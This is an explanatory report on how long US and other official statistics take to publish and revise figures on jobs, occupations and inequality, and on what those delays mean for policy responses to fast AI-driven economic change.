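# Reporting lags in official statistics and the response to fast AI change

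## Why official statistics arrive late

Government agencies compile official statistics on jobs, prices, incomes, deaths and illness. Governments rely on them when deciding whether to pay out aid, change interest rates or spend more on public health. Some figures appear a few weeks after the events they cover and others years after, and agencies keep correcting many of them as better records come in. The delay does little harm while conditions change slowly. If artificial intelligence (AI) alters employment, incomes or health within months, a government that waits for the figures may act after much of the change has happened.

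### One job loss, from dismissal to statistic

Suppose an insurance company moves part of its claims work to an AI system and dismisses a claims clerk on Wednesday, September 9, 2026. The monthly US job count comes from a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey of employers. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025) explains that BLS asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. That pay period is the survey's *reference period*, the week, month or year that a statistic describes.

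The company pays weekly, so its September reference period runs from Sunday the 6th to Saturday the 12th. BLS counts a job if the worker received pay for any part of the period. The clerk worked on Tuesday the 8th, so her job still counts in September. It first drops out of the count in the pay period that includes October 12, which ends on Saturday, October 17.

The first estimate uses reports that reach BLS by the last Friday of the month, here October 30. Software screens the reports for likely errors, staff contact employers again about answers that look wrong, and analysts check the resulting estimates. BLS also removes seasonal swings and uses a model to allow for businesses too new to be in the sample. According to BLS, the first national figure typically appears on the third Friday after the reference period ends, which is November 6 for the October figure. The *publication lag*,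 the time from the end of the reference period to the first published figure, is 20 days.

The clerk lost her job 58 days before that release. The first 38 of those days passed before the end of the first reference period that didn't include her job. That wait comes from the survey's *frequency*, or how often the agency takes the measurement. If the company had dismissed her on Friday, September 4, the September figure would have reflected the loss on October 2, only 28 days later. With a quarterly or yearly series, the wait for the period to end can last months, so the publication lag alone understates how old the news is.

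The survey may miss a worker's job. BLS's *Monthly Employment Situation Report* notes that the sample covers about 30 percent of employment, so BLS uses losses at sampled firms to estimate losses elsewhere. Once a year, in the *benchmark revision*, BLS corrects the total to a nearly complete count drawn mainly from employers' unemployment insurance tax filings.

Before that, BLS changes each month's figure twice as more reports arrive. A *revision* is any later change to a published figure. The first estimate for September 2026, published on October 2, was a gain of 29,000 jobs, as CBS News' *Employers across the U.S. added 29,000 jobs in September, short of forecasts* reported. BLS then raised the estimate to 60,000 and, on December 4, cut it to 3,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Payroll Data Put Combined September-October Gain at 147,000* (2026). Each number belongs to a different *vintage*,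 the data series as it stood on a given date. An official who looked in November saw modest growth in a month that, by the December vintage, had almost none. Anyone judging that official's decision has to use the November vintage. An agency's figures for a period are *provisional data* until it has received and checked all the records for that period.

### Three faults that go by the name of lag

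People complain of "lag" about three different problems, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes the figure has not been published yet. For example, no published job count reflected the clerk's dismissal between September 9 and November 6. Only faster collection, another data source or an estimate of current employment could have filled that gap.

Statistical agencies sometimes revise a figure after publishing it. Publishing it sooner would lead to larger revisions, because fewer employers would have reported by then. A user can wait for the revised figures, or act on the first one and allow for revisions of the usual size.

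Sometimes a published figure, even a final one, is too coarse to show the affected group. The data behind the headline job count record workers' industries but not their occupations, as Brookings' *Measuring a dynamic economy* points out. They would show a fall in insurance employment but not a shift within insurance from claims clerks to software staff, and publishing them sooner would not change that. BLS publishes a separate series on employment and wages by occupation, but Brookings warns that users cannot reliably compare it over time. This makes AI's effects harder to track, because AI can take over the tasks of one occupation without affecting the rest of an industry's workforce.

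### Why agencies take the time

Much of the delay comes from respondents. Employers have to run their payrolls before they can report them, and many answer late. The first estimate uses data collected over 10 to 16 days. The Congressional Research Service found that in 2024, 60.4 percent of participating employers had reported by the first estimate, 89 percent by the second and 90.9 percent by the third. Waiting one month after the first estimate would therefore have brought in most of the missing reports, while a second month would have added very few.

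Agencies then check and code the data. Job titles and causes of death are often recorded in someone's own words, and staff or software must convert them to standard codes before counting them. Errors matter more in small groups, where one misreported payroll can look like a trend.

Detailed statistics also take time because monthly samples of small groups are too small to be precise. The household survey that yields the US unemployment rate covers about 60,000 eligible households a month, roughly one in 2,200, so an occupation with 200,000 members would have about 90 of them in the sample. If 5 percent of its members were out of work, the standard error of the monthly estimate (the typical size of the chance error) would be about √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 90), or 2.3 percentage points, treating the survey as a simple random sample. BLS puts the chance that an estimate falls within 1.6 standard errors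 of the truth at about 90 percent, and here that range runs from 1.3 to 8.7 percent. A doubling of unemployment in the occupation could easily be mistaken for sampling error. Statisticians can narrow the range by pooling twelve months of answers, but not as much as with twelve fresh samples, because each household answers for four months in a row. The pooled figure also describes a whole year, and the middle of that year is already six months past when it ends.

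Confidentiality mostly reduces the detail in published statistics. Agencies promise not to reveal what any one respondent reported, so they merge or withhold table entries based on data from only two or three firms. Horrigan (2026), in *How Can We Improve Trust in Federal Economic Statistics?*, treats breaking that promise and releasing data early as the same kind of harm, because either undermines trust, even when accidental.

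Agencies set publication dates in advance to prevent early release. Horrigan recounts that before they did this, President Eisenhower gave out favorable unemployment figures ahead of the November elections of 1954, 1956 and 1958. Job and price figures also move financial markets, and a trader who saw them an hour early could profit at everyone else's expense. A fixed date delays figures that are ready early, but it leaves politicians no say in the timing. Even so, in 2024 BLS released some price data early and a preliminary benchmark late. It attributed both incidents to human error, with a failed software update contributing to the first.

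### Timeliness, accuracy and detail

Statistical agencies describe a trade-off between speed and accuracy. BLS's *Revisions* page says, "We balance speed of collection and processing with user needs for accuracy," and explains that the agency doesn't wait for every report because users want the earliest possible look at the labor market. Agencies can also give up detail. The 1990 *Distinguished Lecture on Economics in Government* observed that producing figures for states or local areas can come at the expense of reliable national ones.

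Agencies often respond by publishing more than one series on the same subject. Northern Kentucky University's *Why Release and Revision Schedules Matter in Data Analysis* (2025) contrasts the quick but broad monthly job count with the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which comes later but covers 95 percent of US jobs and includes industries as narrow as bottled water manufacturing. The right balance depends on how the data will be used. The Federal Statistical Office of Germany's *The need for more timely information versus reliability and international comparability* (2000) distinguished short-term economic statistics from structural data, which describe how an economy is built, because timeliness does not matter equally for both.

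The severity of the trade-off between speed and accuracy depends partly on money. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) traces the trade-off to users' conflicting demands combined with limited statistical resources. If so, a larger budget could speed up releases somewhat without losing accuracy, by paying for bigger samples or more staff to chase late reports. But Horrigan cites a 2025 finding by the American Statistical Association that eight of thirteen US federal statistical agencies had lost at least 16 percent of their purchasing power since 2009.

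Early figures may be least dependable when the economy is changing rapidly, which is when a government most wants them. The model that BLS uses for business openings and closings relies on past patterns, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it can make first estimates less accurate at such times. Agencies maintain that early figures are good enough to act on. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US gross domestic product, reports from periodic reviews of its own estimates that its updates are generally small and do not substantively change the overall picture (BEA 2026). That is reassuring about the whole economy in ordinary times, but it is weaker evidence about a single occupation or a sudden change.

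Publishing early is also politically risky. In 2025 BLS lowered its estimates of job gains for May and June by a combined 258,000, and the administration fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, amid accusations of manipulation. Horrigan considers the revisions large but entirely explainable by late reports, seasonal adjustment and a weak labor market.

People who use official statistics want them to be both timely and accurate. In the speech *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026), as chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cautioned against setting policy on "stale or inaccurate data" and asked for data as "relevant, contemporaneous, accurate, and actionable as possible." These demands are fair, but an agency with a fixed budget can often meet one only by falling short on another.

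### From the figure to the response

Publishing the figures does not by itself help the clerk. Someone has to notice that the fall in jobs is more than noise, a legislature or an agency has to choose a response, and an office has to deliver it. The *total response delay* is the time from a change in the world until help or restraint takes effect. It is the sum of four delays: publishing the data, detecting the change, choosing a response and carrying it out.

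These parts extend an older scheme from the economist Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), which divided the delay in countering an economic disturbance into three lags: between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and its effects. Economists now usually speak of the *inside lag*, the time a government takes to recognize a problem and act on it, and the *outside lag*, the time the action then takes to work.

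| Part of the delay | Begins with | Ends with | Friedman's division | Inside or outside lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | The event | The first figure that reflects it | Need to recognition | Inside |
| Detecting | That figure | A judgment that the change is real | Need to recognition | Inside |
| Deciding | That judgment | Adoption of a measure | Recognition to action | Inside |
| Carrying out | Adoption | Help or restraint taking effect | Recognition to action while officials prepare, then action to effects | Inside, then outside |

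The publishing delay includes the wait for the reference period to end, so in the clerk's case it is 58 days rather than 20. Separating it from the detection delay makes sense because shortening one can lengthen the other. A rougher figure published two weeks sooner may leave analysts needing another month of data before they believe it. Lumen Learning's *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective*, a textbook chapter, allows several months before anyone realizes there is a problem.

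The later delays depend on the policy instrument. Friedman observed that a central bank can buy or sell securities very promptly, while a tax change has to wait for new forms and notice to taxpayers, and new public spending is likely to take longest to start. He suspected that the order reverses once the action begins, with spending taking effect fastest and monetary policy slowest, but he called much of this conjecture.

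Economists disputed the length of the outside lag for decades. Hamburger, in *The Lag in the Effect of Monetary Policy*, surveyed the evidence in 1971 and found that estimates depended largely on how researchers measured monetary policy. The full effect on national output came within four or five quarters when they used the money supply, but took two and a half years when they used a particular measure of bank reserves, with less than 40 percent of it coming in the first five quarters. These estimates concern spending across an entire economy, so they are a poor guide to direct help. A cash payment starts helping a dismissed worker when it arrives, so almost all of its delay is inside lag, the part that late statistics lengthen.

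Some policies avoid most of that delay. If the clerk claims unemployment insurance, her claim starts the payment, and no official needs to see a job figure first. Friedman argued for automatic taxes and benefits partly because they have no recognition lag and, if well administered, can have a negligible lag before action.

A *contingent policy* is one whose start, size or end depends on later measurements. For example, a town might ban garden hoses when its reservoir falls below a set level and lift the ban when the water returns.

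Contingent policies differ in how much they depend on published statistics. *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers from the Great Recession and the COVID Recession* (Dynan and Elmendorf, 2025) cites a distinction from the economist Olivier Blanchard. Truly automatic measures adjust as each person's income or employment changes, while "quasi-automatic" ones start when an observable quantity, such as the unemployment rate, reaches a set value. A quasi-automatic measure can remove most of the delay in deciding, because lawmakers have agreed on the response in advance, but it still can't start until the figure is published.

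Officials sometimes know more than the figures show. In March 2020, before official data showed any fall in production or employment, it was clear that the spread of COVID would shut down large parts of the economy, and Congress acted that month. Dynan and Elmendorf conclude that the extra automatic measure they simulated would have responded more slowly. But a shutdown is unusually easy to see. If many firms each dismissed a few clerks at a time, officials would have much less to act on before the statistics arrived.

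## When employment figures arrive and how much they change

The US government publishes six main series on employment. The ones published soonest give little detail about which kinds of work are disappearing, so anyone tracking AI's effect on jobs has to combine them with more detailed series that come out late.

### The main US series

The headline job count comes from the Current Employment Statistics (CES), a monthly survey of employers. BLS publishes the CES together with the Current Population Survey (CPS), the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) collects data from employers on vacancies, hiring and departures. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) counts the jobs reported on employers' unemployment insurance tax filings. Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) surveys employers about the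 kinds of work their staff do. The Census Bureau runs the remaining program, Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics (LEHD), which links individual workers to their employers over time.

| Series | What it counts | Frequency | Publication lag | Revisions | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES | Jobs on employers' payrolls | Monthly | About 3 weeks | In each of the next two months, then a yearly benchmark | Industry, state and metropolitan area; no occupations |
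| CPS | People in work, unemployed or outside the labor force | Monthly | About 3 weeks | Yearly, to seasonal adjustment and population totals | Occupation, age, sex and race, but small samples |
| JOLTS | Job openings, hires and separations | Monthly | About 5 weeks | The next month, then yearly | Broad industry, region and state; no occupations |
| QCEW | Jobs on tax filings | Quarterly | About 5 months | In later quarters, as filings arrive or change | Narrow industry and county; no occupations |
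| LEHD | Workers matched to employers, with their earnings | Quarterly | 4 to 6 months | With later releases | Industry, place and worker characteristics; no occupations |
| OEWS | Jobs and wages by occupation | Yearly | About 11 months | None as a rule; each year brings a new estimate | Hundreds of occupations, by industry, state and metropolitan area |

The LEHD lag comes from Beech's guide to the federal sources, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026). Beech also lists a lag of about six months for OEWS, which looks too short, since BLS published its May 2023 estimates in April 2024. Some LEHD products take much longer than six months. On November 5, 2026, the Census Bureau released its 2024 data on where people live and work (Newsroom America, *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey*,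 2026), 22 months after that year ended.

On August 27, 2026, users had figures from the monthly survey (CES) through July, but figures from the tax-based count (QCEW) only through the previous December (Berger, 2026, *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*). BLS published the QCEW counts for January to March the next day, 150 days after the quarter ended. By then, a job lost in early January had been gone for more than seven months.

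The series also differ in whom they cover. CES leaves out farm workers, people who work in private households and self-employed people whose businesses are not incorporated. CPS includes them all. A freelance illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator can therefore affect the unemployment rate but not the headline job count. CPS covers more kinds of workers but measures employment less precisely. BLS considers a monthly change in employment statistically significant at about 122,000 in CES and about 650,000 in CPS.

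JOLTS counts hires and layoffs separately, whereas payroll totals fall in the same way whether employers dismiss people or stop replacing those who leave. If firms respond to AI mainly by not hiring, the JOLTS count of hires could drop while layoffs and new benefit claims stay low. But JOLTS, like CES, has no breakdown by occupation.

### A job lost in April 2025

Suppose an employer with a weekly payroll dismissed a worker on Friday, April 4, 2025. The reference period for April began two days later, so the job loss belonged in the April count. BLS published its first estimate for April on May 2, four weeks after the dismissal, and later revised it three times.

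| Date of release | Change in US jobs, April 2025 | What BLS had added |
|---|---|---|
| May 2, 2025 | +177,000 | First estimate |
| June 6, 2025 | +147,000 | Later reports from employers |
| July 3, 2025 | +158,000 | Further reports |
| February 11, 2026 | +108,000 | March 2025 benchmark, new seasonal factors and a new allowance for business openings and closings |
| February 5, 2027 (scheduled) | Not yet known | March 2026 benchmark |

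The February 2026 figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026), lowered the April gain by 50,000 jobs and the total number of jobs in April by 948,000, from 159.4 million to 158.5 million. Most of the error in the total had built up over the preceding year. A policy tied to the total number of jobs would have faced a far larger correction than one tied to the latest monthly change.

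The April 2025 figure still isn't final. The benchmark that BLS applied in February 2026 corrected the March 2025 total using a near-complete count of jobs. For April, BLS added the survey's estimate of that month's change to the corrected March total. The next benchmark, which uses the count for March 2026, will replace that estimate. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which follows the BLS calendar, lists February 5, 2027 as the release date, 22 months after the dismissal.

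The wait for a benchmark is longest for April figures and shortens by one month for each month through the following March. BLS benchmarked its March 2025 figure after 11 months. BLS estimated that 6,000 jobs were lost in November 2026, and on the usual calendar it will benchmark that estimate in February 2028. The seasonally adjusted figure can still change a little after that, because BLS recalculates five years of seasonal factors every year.

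Officials can see the tax records for April well before the 22 months are up. QCEW contains a separate job count for each month, and its figures for April to June 2025 were already public in February 2026, but BLS does not use them in the monthly series until the benchmark. Shortly after BLS cut its estimate of job growth during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, or about 15,000 a month, Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller compared the survey with the available tax counts in *Labor Market Data* (Waller, 2026). He concluded that the figures for April to December were probably still too high. Employment "probably fell in 2025," he said, and the correction would not come until 2027.

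Later evidence makes a fall look less likely. In August 2026 BLS estimated that the next benchmark would lower the March 2026 job total by only 79,000. BLS spreads a benchmark error evenly over twelve months, so nine-twelfths of it, about 59,000, would fall in April to December 2025. That would reduce the year's gain from 181,000 to about 122,000. The final benchmark would have to be about −241,000 to bring the gain to zero. That could happen, and the 181,000 also included a December figure that BLS had yet to finish revising, so almost a year after 2025 ended it was still not certain whether the country had gained or lost jobs that year. The small benchmark also doesn't prove that Waller misread the tax records, because a gap between survey and count in mid-2025 could have closed by the following March.

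### Why the survey needs a benchmark

The CES survey can only cover businesses that BLS knows about. A new firm takes time to appear on the list from which BLS draws its sample, and BLS adds new businesses to the survey only twice a year. The survey also misses jobs lost when firms close, because a firm that has shut down does not respond, as Baker (2026) notes in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*. A closed firm can look the same as one that is late with its report.

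The BLS birth-death model uses past QCEW values, which arrive months late, to forecast the net effect of business openings and closings on jobs. If AI let founders start companies with half the usual staff, a forecast based on earlier start-ups would count jobs that did not exist. In February 2026, BLS began including current survey information in the model each month, which should make it respond sooner to such a change.

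The benchmark starts with a single month, March, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025) describes. Unemployment insurance filings cover about 97 percent of the jobs within the survey's scope, and BLS estimates the other 3 percent from sources such as railroad retirement records. BLS then replaces the survey's March figure for each detailed industry with this combined count and adds up the results.

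That leaves the eleven months between one March and the next. BLS assumes that the error grew at a steady rate. If *B* is the benchmark error and *k* is the number of months since the previous March, then

revised jobs in month *k* = original estimate + (*k* ÷ 12) × *B*.

Each month's job change therefore moves by one-twelfth of the benchmark revision. The March 2025 revision was −862,000 before seasonal adjustment, or about −72,000 a month. For April 2025, the preliminary error of −79,000 would lower the gain by about 7,000, to roughly 101,000, before BLS updates its seasonal factors.

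Because the benchmark assumes that the survey's error grew steadily, it can put a sudden event in the wrong months. If firms with 120,000 workers closed in January 2026 because customers had switched to AI services, and the survey recorded none of the losses, the benchmark would subtract 10,000 from each month's job change from April 2025 through March 2026. The published series would show a gentle weakening that began nine months before the closures. QCEW's monthly counts would place the loss in January, so researchers who want to date an abrupt change should use those.

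### The last three benchmarks

BLS publishes a preliminary estimate of each benchmark in late summer and applies the final one the following February. The March 2024 and March 2025 benchmarks were unusually large.

| Benchmark month | Preliminary, not seasonally adjusted | Final, not seasonally adjusted | Final, seasonally adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 (−0.4%) | −589,000 |
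| March 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 (−0.5%) | −898,000 |
| March 2026 | −79,000 | Due February 2027 | Due February 2027 |

The unadjusted figures are −598,000, −862,000 and −79,000. Commentators, including Baker, often give the second as −898,000, which is seasonally adjusted. The 36,000-job difference matters little here, but it is larger than the job growth BLS reports for many months.

In the ten years before the March 2024 benchmark, the average absolute error was 0.1 percent of employment, and the largest was 0.3 percent. The errors for March 2024 and March 2025 were both larger than any in that decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), published on August 28, 2026, puts the preliminary figure for March 2026 back within the normal range. Baker suggests that lower immigration may explain part of the improvement.

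Preliminary benchmarks can change considerably. HR Brew (2025) reports that the estimate for March 2024 fell by more than a quarter, from 818,000 to 598,000, by the time BLS applied it. The estimate for March 2025 changed by only 49,000. BLS does not alter the monthly series when it publishes the preliminary figure, so from late August until February officials have to remember that the published job total is probably wrong by a roughly known amount.

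The national total can also look accurate because errors in different industries cancel. The March 2021 benchmark lowered the estimate of total employment by just 7,000 jobs, although BLS had overstated employment in leisure and hospitality by 572,000 and understated it in transportation and warehousing by 270,000.

Job estimates for the information industry, which includes software publishing, news and data processing, have been too high in some years and too low in others. BLS lowered its estimate for March 2024 by 2.1 percent. The preliminary benchmark for March 2026 would raise that month's estimate by 87,000 jobs, or 3 percent, even though it would lower the national total. If an analyst saw information jobs fall by 3 percent in the year to March 2026 and blamed AI, the apparent decline could have been survey error. BLS attributes the larger percentage revisions in individual industries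 mainly to sampling error.

### Occupations

The worst gap for anyone studying AI is in data on occupations. CES, JOLTS, QCEW and LEHD all classify jobs by industry, and one occupation can be spread across many industries. Bookkeepers, for example, work for hospitals, builders and schools as well as accounting firms.

Industry totals can move in a misleading direction. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) gives an example from the 1990s, when American manufacturers began to hire factory workers through staffing agencies. The workers did the same jobs in the same plants but were counted under employment services instead of manufacturing. The shift was large enough to determine whether manufacturing production jobs appeared to be rising or falling. A company that closed its customer service department and paid a contractor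 to run a smaller one with AI would have a similar effect on the figures.

The monthly household survey asks about occupation, but it reaches too few people in most occupations to produce reliable estimates, as the earlier example of a 200,000-member occupation showed. OEWS reaches hundreds of thousands of employers. To get that many reports, BLS combines three years of data collection in each estimate.

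Suppose an occupation has 100,000 jobs and loses 30,000 of them in June 2026. If each of the three years counted equally, the May 2027 estimate would be 90,000, because it would combine two years of reports from before the loss with one from after it. On the recent calendar, BLS would publish that estimate in about April 2028. The May 2028 estimate would be 80,000. Only the May 2029 estimate, due in about April 2030, would give the true figure of 70,000, almost four years after the loss. BLS's actual method is more elaborate than a simple average, but the Congressional Research Service similarly concludes that users can measure changes in an occupation with these data only over three-year periods.

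New occupations take even longer to appear in the figures. Federal agencies classify jobs using the Standard Occupational Classification, which they last updated in 2018. That update gave data scientists their own entry. BLS had previously counted them under "Mathematical Occupations – All Other," so no official figure could show how quickly their number was growing. The next version is due to come into use in 2028. If employers started to report under it that year, BLS would not have three full years of data until 2031. An occupation that AI created in 2025 could therefore remain in a catch-all category for six years. Some observers have suggested more frequent updates, and some have proposed adding occupation questions to JOLTS, which would provide monthly data on hiring by occupation.

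None of the six series records why a job disappeared, and asking employers only partly fills that gap. From 2004 to 2011, BLS asked firms that carried out mass layoffs for the cause, and they attributed an average of 11,000 job losses a year to moving work abroad. Later research associated rising imports from China with the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year. The two figures measure different things, because a factory can lose business to imports without moving any work abroad. For this reason, the Congressional Research Service expects the same problem with AI. A firm that shrinks because a competitor adopted AI may report only poor sales. Employers may also exaggerate AI's role to seem innovative, or play it down to avoid upsetting staff.

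### Falling response rates

Fewer households and employers now answer government surveys. The Census Bureau says response rates for all its household surveys have declined steadily for years, while labor and travel costs have risen and interviewers have to make more attempts to reach enough people. The CPS response rate fell from about 90 percent in the early 2010s to 64.3 percent in January 2026, though winter storms made that month's rate lower than usual. The Census Bureau and BLS have been working since 2023 on a redesign to keep the survey viable.

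*Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, by the BLS economists Manning and Mance, reports that response rates to the employer survey have also been lower in the 2020s than before. This problem is separate from late reporting. The 60.4 percent of employers who had answered by the first estimate in 2024 is a share of those who take part, so it excludes firms in the sample that refuse altogether.

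Fewer survey responses make estimates noisier and more dependent on which employers choose to reply. If firms that are cutting staff are less likely to reply, the survey will overstate employment, and a larger sample with the same pattern of replies will not fix the error. QCEW largely avoids this problem because the law requires nearly all employers to file the tax reports it uses.

Brett Matsumoto, who became BLS commissioner in August 2026, told the Senate that falling response rates threaten the reliability of a statistical system built on surveys and may already be affecting revisions. Matsumoto promised research into other data that could supplement or replace survey answers. The benchmarks alone do not show how much low response has reduced accuracy. The two large errors came in a period of low response, but so did the tiny total error for March 2021 and the small preliminary error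 for March 2026.

### The autumn 2025 shutdown

A funding dispute in Congress closed much of the federal government from October 1 to November 12, 2025. BLS published its September jobs report on November 20 instead of October 3. Interviewers did not carry out the household survey for October, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month. The jobs report of December 2026 still marked the gap.

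BLS could recover the employer figures for October 2025 afterward because companies keep payroll records. It currently estimates a loss of 140,000 jobs that month, the largest monthly fall of the year. The household survey has no data for that month, so it can't show which groups became unemployed or left the labor force.

The missing data affected decisions too. In January 2026 the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee left interest rates unchanged. Waller, who voted for a cut because he thought the labor market was at risk, said some colleagues had cited the lack of data as a reason to pause. A second, shorter shutdown then delayed the benchmark from February 6 to February 11, according to the accounting firm RSM.

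### The dismissal of the BLS commissioner

The August 1 report revised the job figures for May and June 2025 by 258,000 and put July's gain at only 73,000. President Donald Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. Trump accused McEntarfer of manipulating the report and offered no evidence, according to Mutikani's (2026) Reuters article, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*.

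Later data are strong evidence against the accusation. If BLS had been making the job market look worse than it was, the tax records should have shown more jobs than the survey did. They showed 898,000 fewer in March 2025, after seasonal adjustment. BLS has since lowered its estimates for the disputed months again, to a gain of 13,000 jobs in May and a loss of 20,000 in June. July's gain is now 64,000.

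The White House first chose E.J. Antoni, chief economist of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to run BLS. It withdrew the nomination in September after critics questioned his qualifications, Newsday reported. The Senate confirmed Matsumoto, who had worked at BLS since 2015, by 51 votes to 47 on August 7, 2026, after a year without a confirmed commissioner. Matsumoto testified that career staff would approve any change to data or methods and that BLS would announce it in advance.

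The episode gives users of the figures a concern beyond the usual ones about accuracy, because an agency whose head can lose her job over a large revision has a reason to delay or soften the next one. Such revisions are most likely when the economy changes direction. Nothing in the later revisions suggests that BLS has delayed or softened any. It made its large cut to the September 2026 figure in the ordinary way, four months after Matsumoto's confirmation.

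### Britain's Labour Force Survey

Britain's official unemployment rate comes from the Labour Force Survey, a household survey whose quality has deteriorated considerably. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes the rate monthly, but each figure covers three months and appears about six weeks after they end. The rate for July to September, for example, comes out in mid-November, three months after the middle of that period.

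The survey's response rate fell sharply after the COVID pandemic, to below 20 percent in 2023. That October the ONS suspended the survey's headline estimates because it no longer considered them reliable enough. For several months it published substitutes built from payroll tax records and counts of people claiming benefits. It resumed the survey estimates in February 2024 with new population weights, and labelled them "official statistics in development" to warn users that they were less dependable than before.

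The ONS has since enlarged the sample and sent interviewers back to people's homes, which raised the number of responses. In the long term, it plans to replace the survey with a new one that most people would complete online. It had hoped to switch in 2024 but found problems in testing. In 2025 it was still publishing the old survey under the warning label, and it expected to switch in November 2026 at the earliest, or in 2027 if the new survey wasn't ready by then.

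## When inequality figures arrive

When the insurance company in the earlier example replaced a claims clerk with an AI system, her pay stopped and the company's costs fell. Job figures can reflect the lost job within two months, but they do not show who received the savings, which could have gone to customers, managers, shareholders or the AI supplier. Finding that out takes inequality statistics, many of which appear nine months to three years after the period they describe.

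### Four kinds of inequality

Wage inequality is the difference in pay among employees. It leaves out anyone without a job, so laying off low-paid clerks can make wages look more equal. Household income combines the earnings of everyone in the home with business profits, investment income and benefits, and statisticians measure it before or after tax. Wealth is what a household owns minus what it owes. Labor's share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of businesses and property. A chief executive's salary counts as labor income, so this share can hold steady while pay becomes much less equal.

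Income before and after means-tested benefits and federal taxes can move in opposite directions. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes the budget for Congress, compared the two in *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026). In 2022, average income before these benefits and taxes rose for every fifth of households except the richest, but average income after them fell for all five groups. In the poorest fifth, the fall followed the end of temporary pandemic relief.

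### The newest data in December 2026

For household income, the main US sources are the Census Bureau's yearly income report, its larger American Community Survey (ACS), the tax returns that the Internal Revenue Service collects, and an analysis by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) that relies on those returns. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) also estimates how total personal income is distributed among households. For wealth, the Federal Reserve runs the Survey of Consumer Finances every three years and publishes quarterly estimates called the Distributional Financial Accounts.

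Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, collects income data through a yearly survey called EU-SILC and publishes flash estimates before the survey results are ready. Britain's main series is Households Below Average Income, published by the Department for Work and Pensions.

| Series | What it measures | Latest period available | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey earnings (CPS) | Employees' weekly pay | Third quarter of 2026* | Under 1 month |
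| Labor's share | Employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 months |
| Distributional Financial Accounts | Household wealth | Second quarter of 2026* | About 3 months |
| Eurostat flash estimates | Expected change in after-tax income inequality and poverty | 2025* | About 6 months |
| Census income report | Household income, mainly before tax | 2025 | 8½ months |
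| Survey of Consumer Finances | Family wealth and income | 2025 | 9 months, every third year |
| ACS, one-year estimates | Household income before tax, including local figures | 2025 | 10 months |
| Households Below Average Income | British household income after tax | April 2024 to March 2025* | About 12 months |
| EU-SILC | European household income after tax | 2024* | About 16 months |
| BEA distribution | Personal income before and after tax | 2024, provisional | 17½ months |
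| US tax returns | Income reported for tax | 2023, with 2024 incomplete | 1 to 2 years |
| CBO distribution | Household income before and after benefits and federal taxes | 2022 | About 3 years |

\* Assumes the agency kept to its usual calendar.

The latest year in CBO's series is 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year, so the series covers about one month of the period in which most people have had access to such systems.

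The income report is much faster. The Census Bureau (2026) scheduled the release of 2025 income figures for September 15, 2026. But the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group, warned in *What to Watch for in Next Week's Release of Census Data on Income, Poverty, and Health Insurance in 2025* that the poverty and health insurance figures would not yet reflect most of the cuts in the tax and spending law that Congress passed in 2025. Other data already showed that millions of people had lost food assistance or health coverage.

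The ACS covers much smaller places, but its figures are older than their label suggests. Beech notes that it asks people about their income over the previous twelve months. Interviews run throughout the year, so someone who answered in January 2025 was describing 2024. Across all the interviews, the midpoint of the income period is around January 1, 2025. The Census Bureau's *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026) gives a release date of October 29, 2026, almost 22 months later. Those estimates cover areas with at least 65,000 people, and a supplement covers areas with at least 20,000. Figures for smaller places come later and pool five years of answers.

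A dispute over confidentiality delayed the survey in 2026. On June 4 the Department of Commerce limited the methods that the Census Bureau and BEA may use to protect respondents' privacy. According to the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), the order would leave people with less privacy, less usable data or both. In August the Census Bureau still had no release date for the one-year figures. The Census Bureau (2026) now plans to publish the five-year figures in January 2027.

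BEA tries to fill the gap with a *nowcast*, an estimate of the present or recent past made before the official figure exists. On June 16, 2026, BEA published provisional figures for 2024 and an experimental nowcast for 2025. BEA's *Distribution of Personal Income* puts the richest fifth's share at 52.8 percent in 2024 and 52.7 percent in 2025. It has no comparable 2025 figure for the top 1 percent. For 2024, it gives only a range for that group, because the tax data that largely determine the group's share had not arrived.

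Eurostat's flash estimates start with households from an earlier survey, update their employment and earnings, and simulate the current tax and benefit rules. About six months after a year ended, they could show how widespread layoffs had affected household incomes. They are less suited to detecting that a few people became very rich.

### Why the top of the distribution comes last

If AI makes a small number of owners much richer, the gains will go to the top of the distribution, which statisticians measure most slowly.

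Much of the gain may come as higher share prices. The Census income report and BEA's personal income measure both exclude capital gains. CBO includes them, but only once the owner sells the asset. Suppose an early investor's AI shares triple in value during 2026 and she sells them in 2028. With the usual extension, she can file her 2028 tax return as late as October 2029. Researchers might have usable data in 2030, and at its recent pace CBO would publish its 2028 figures around the beginning of 2032, more than five years after the shares rose.

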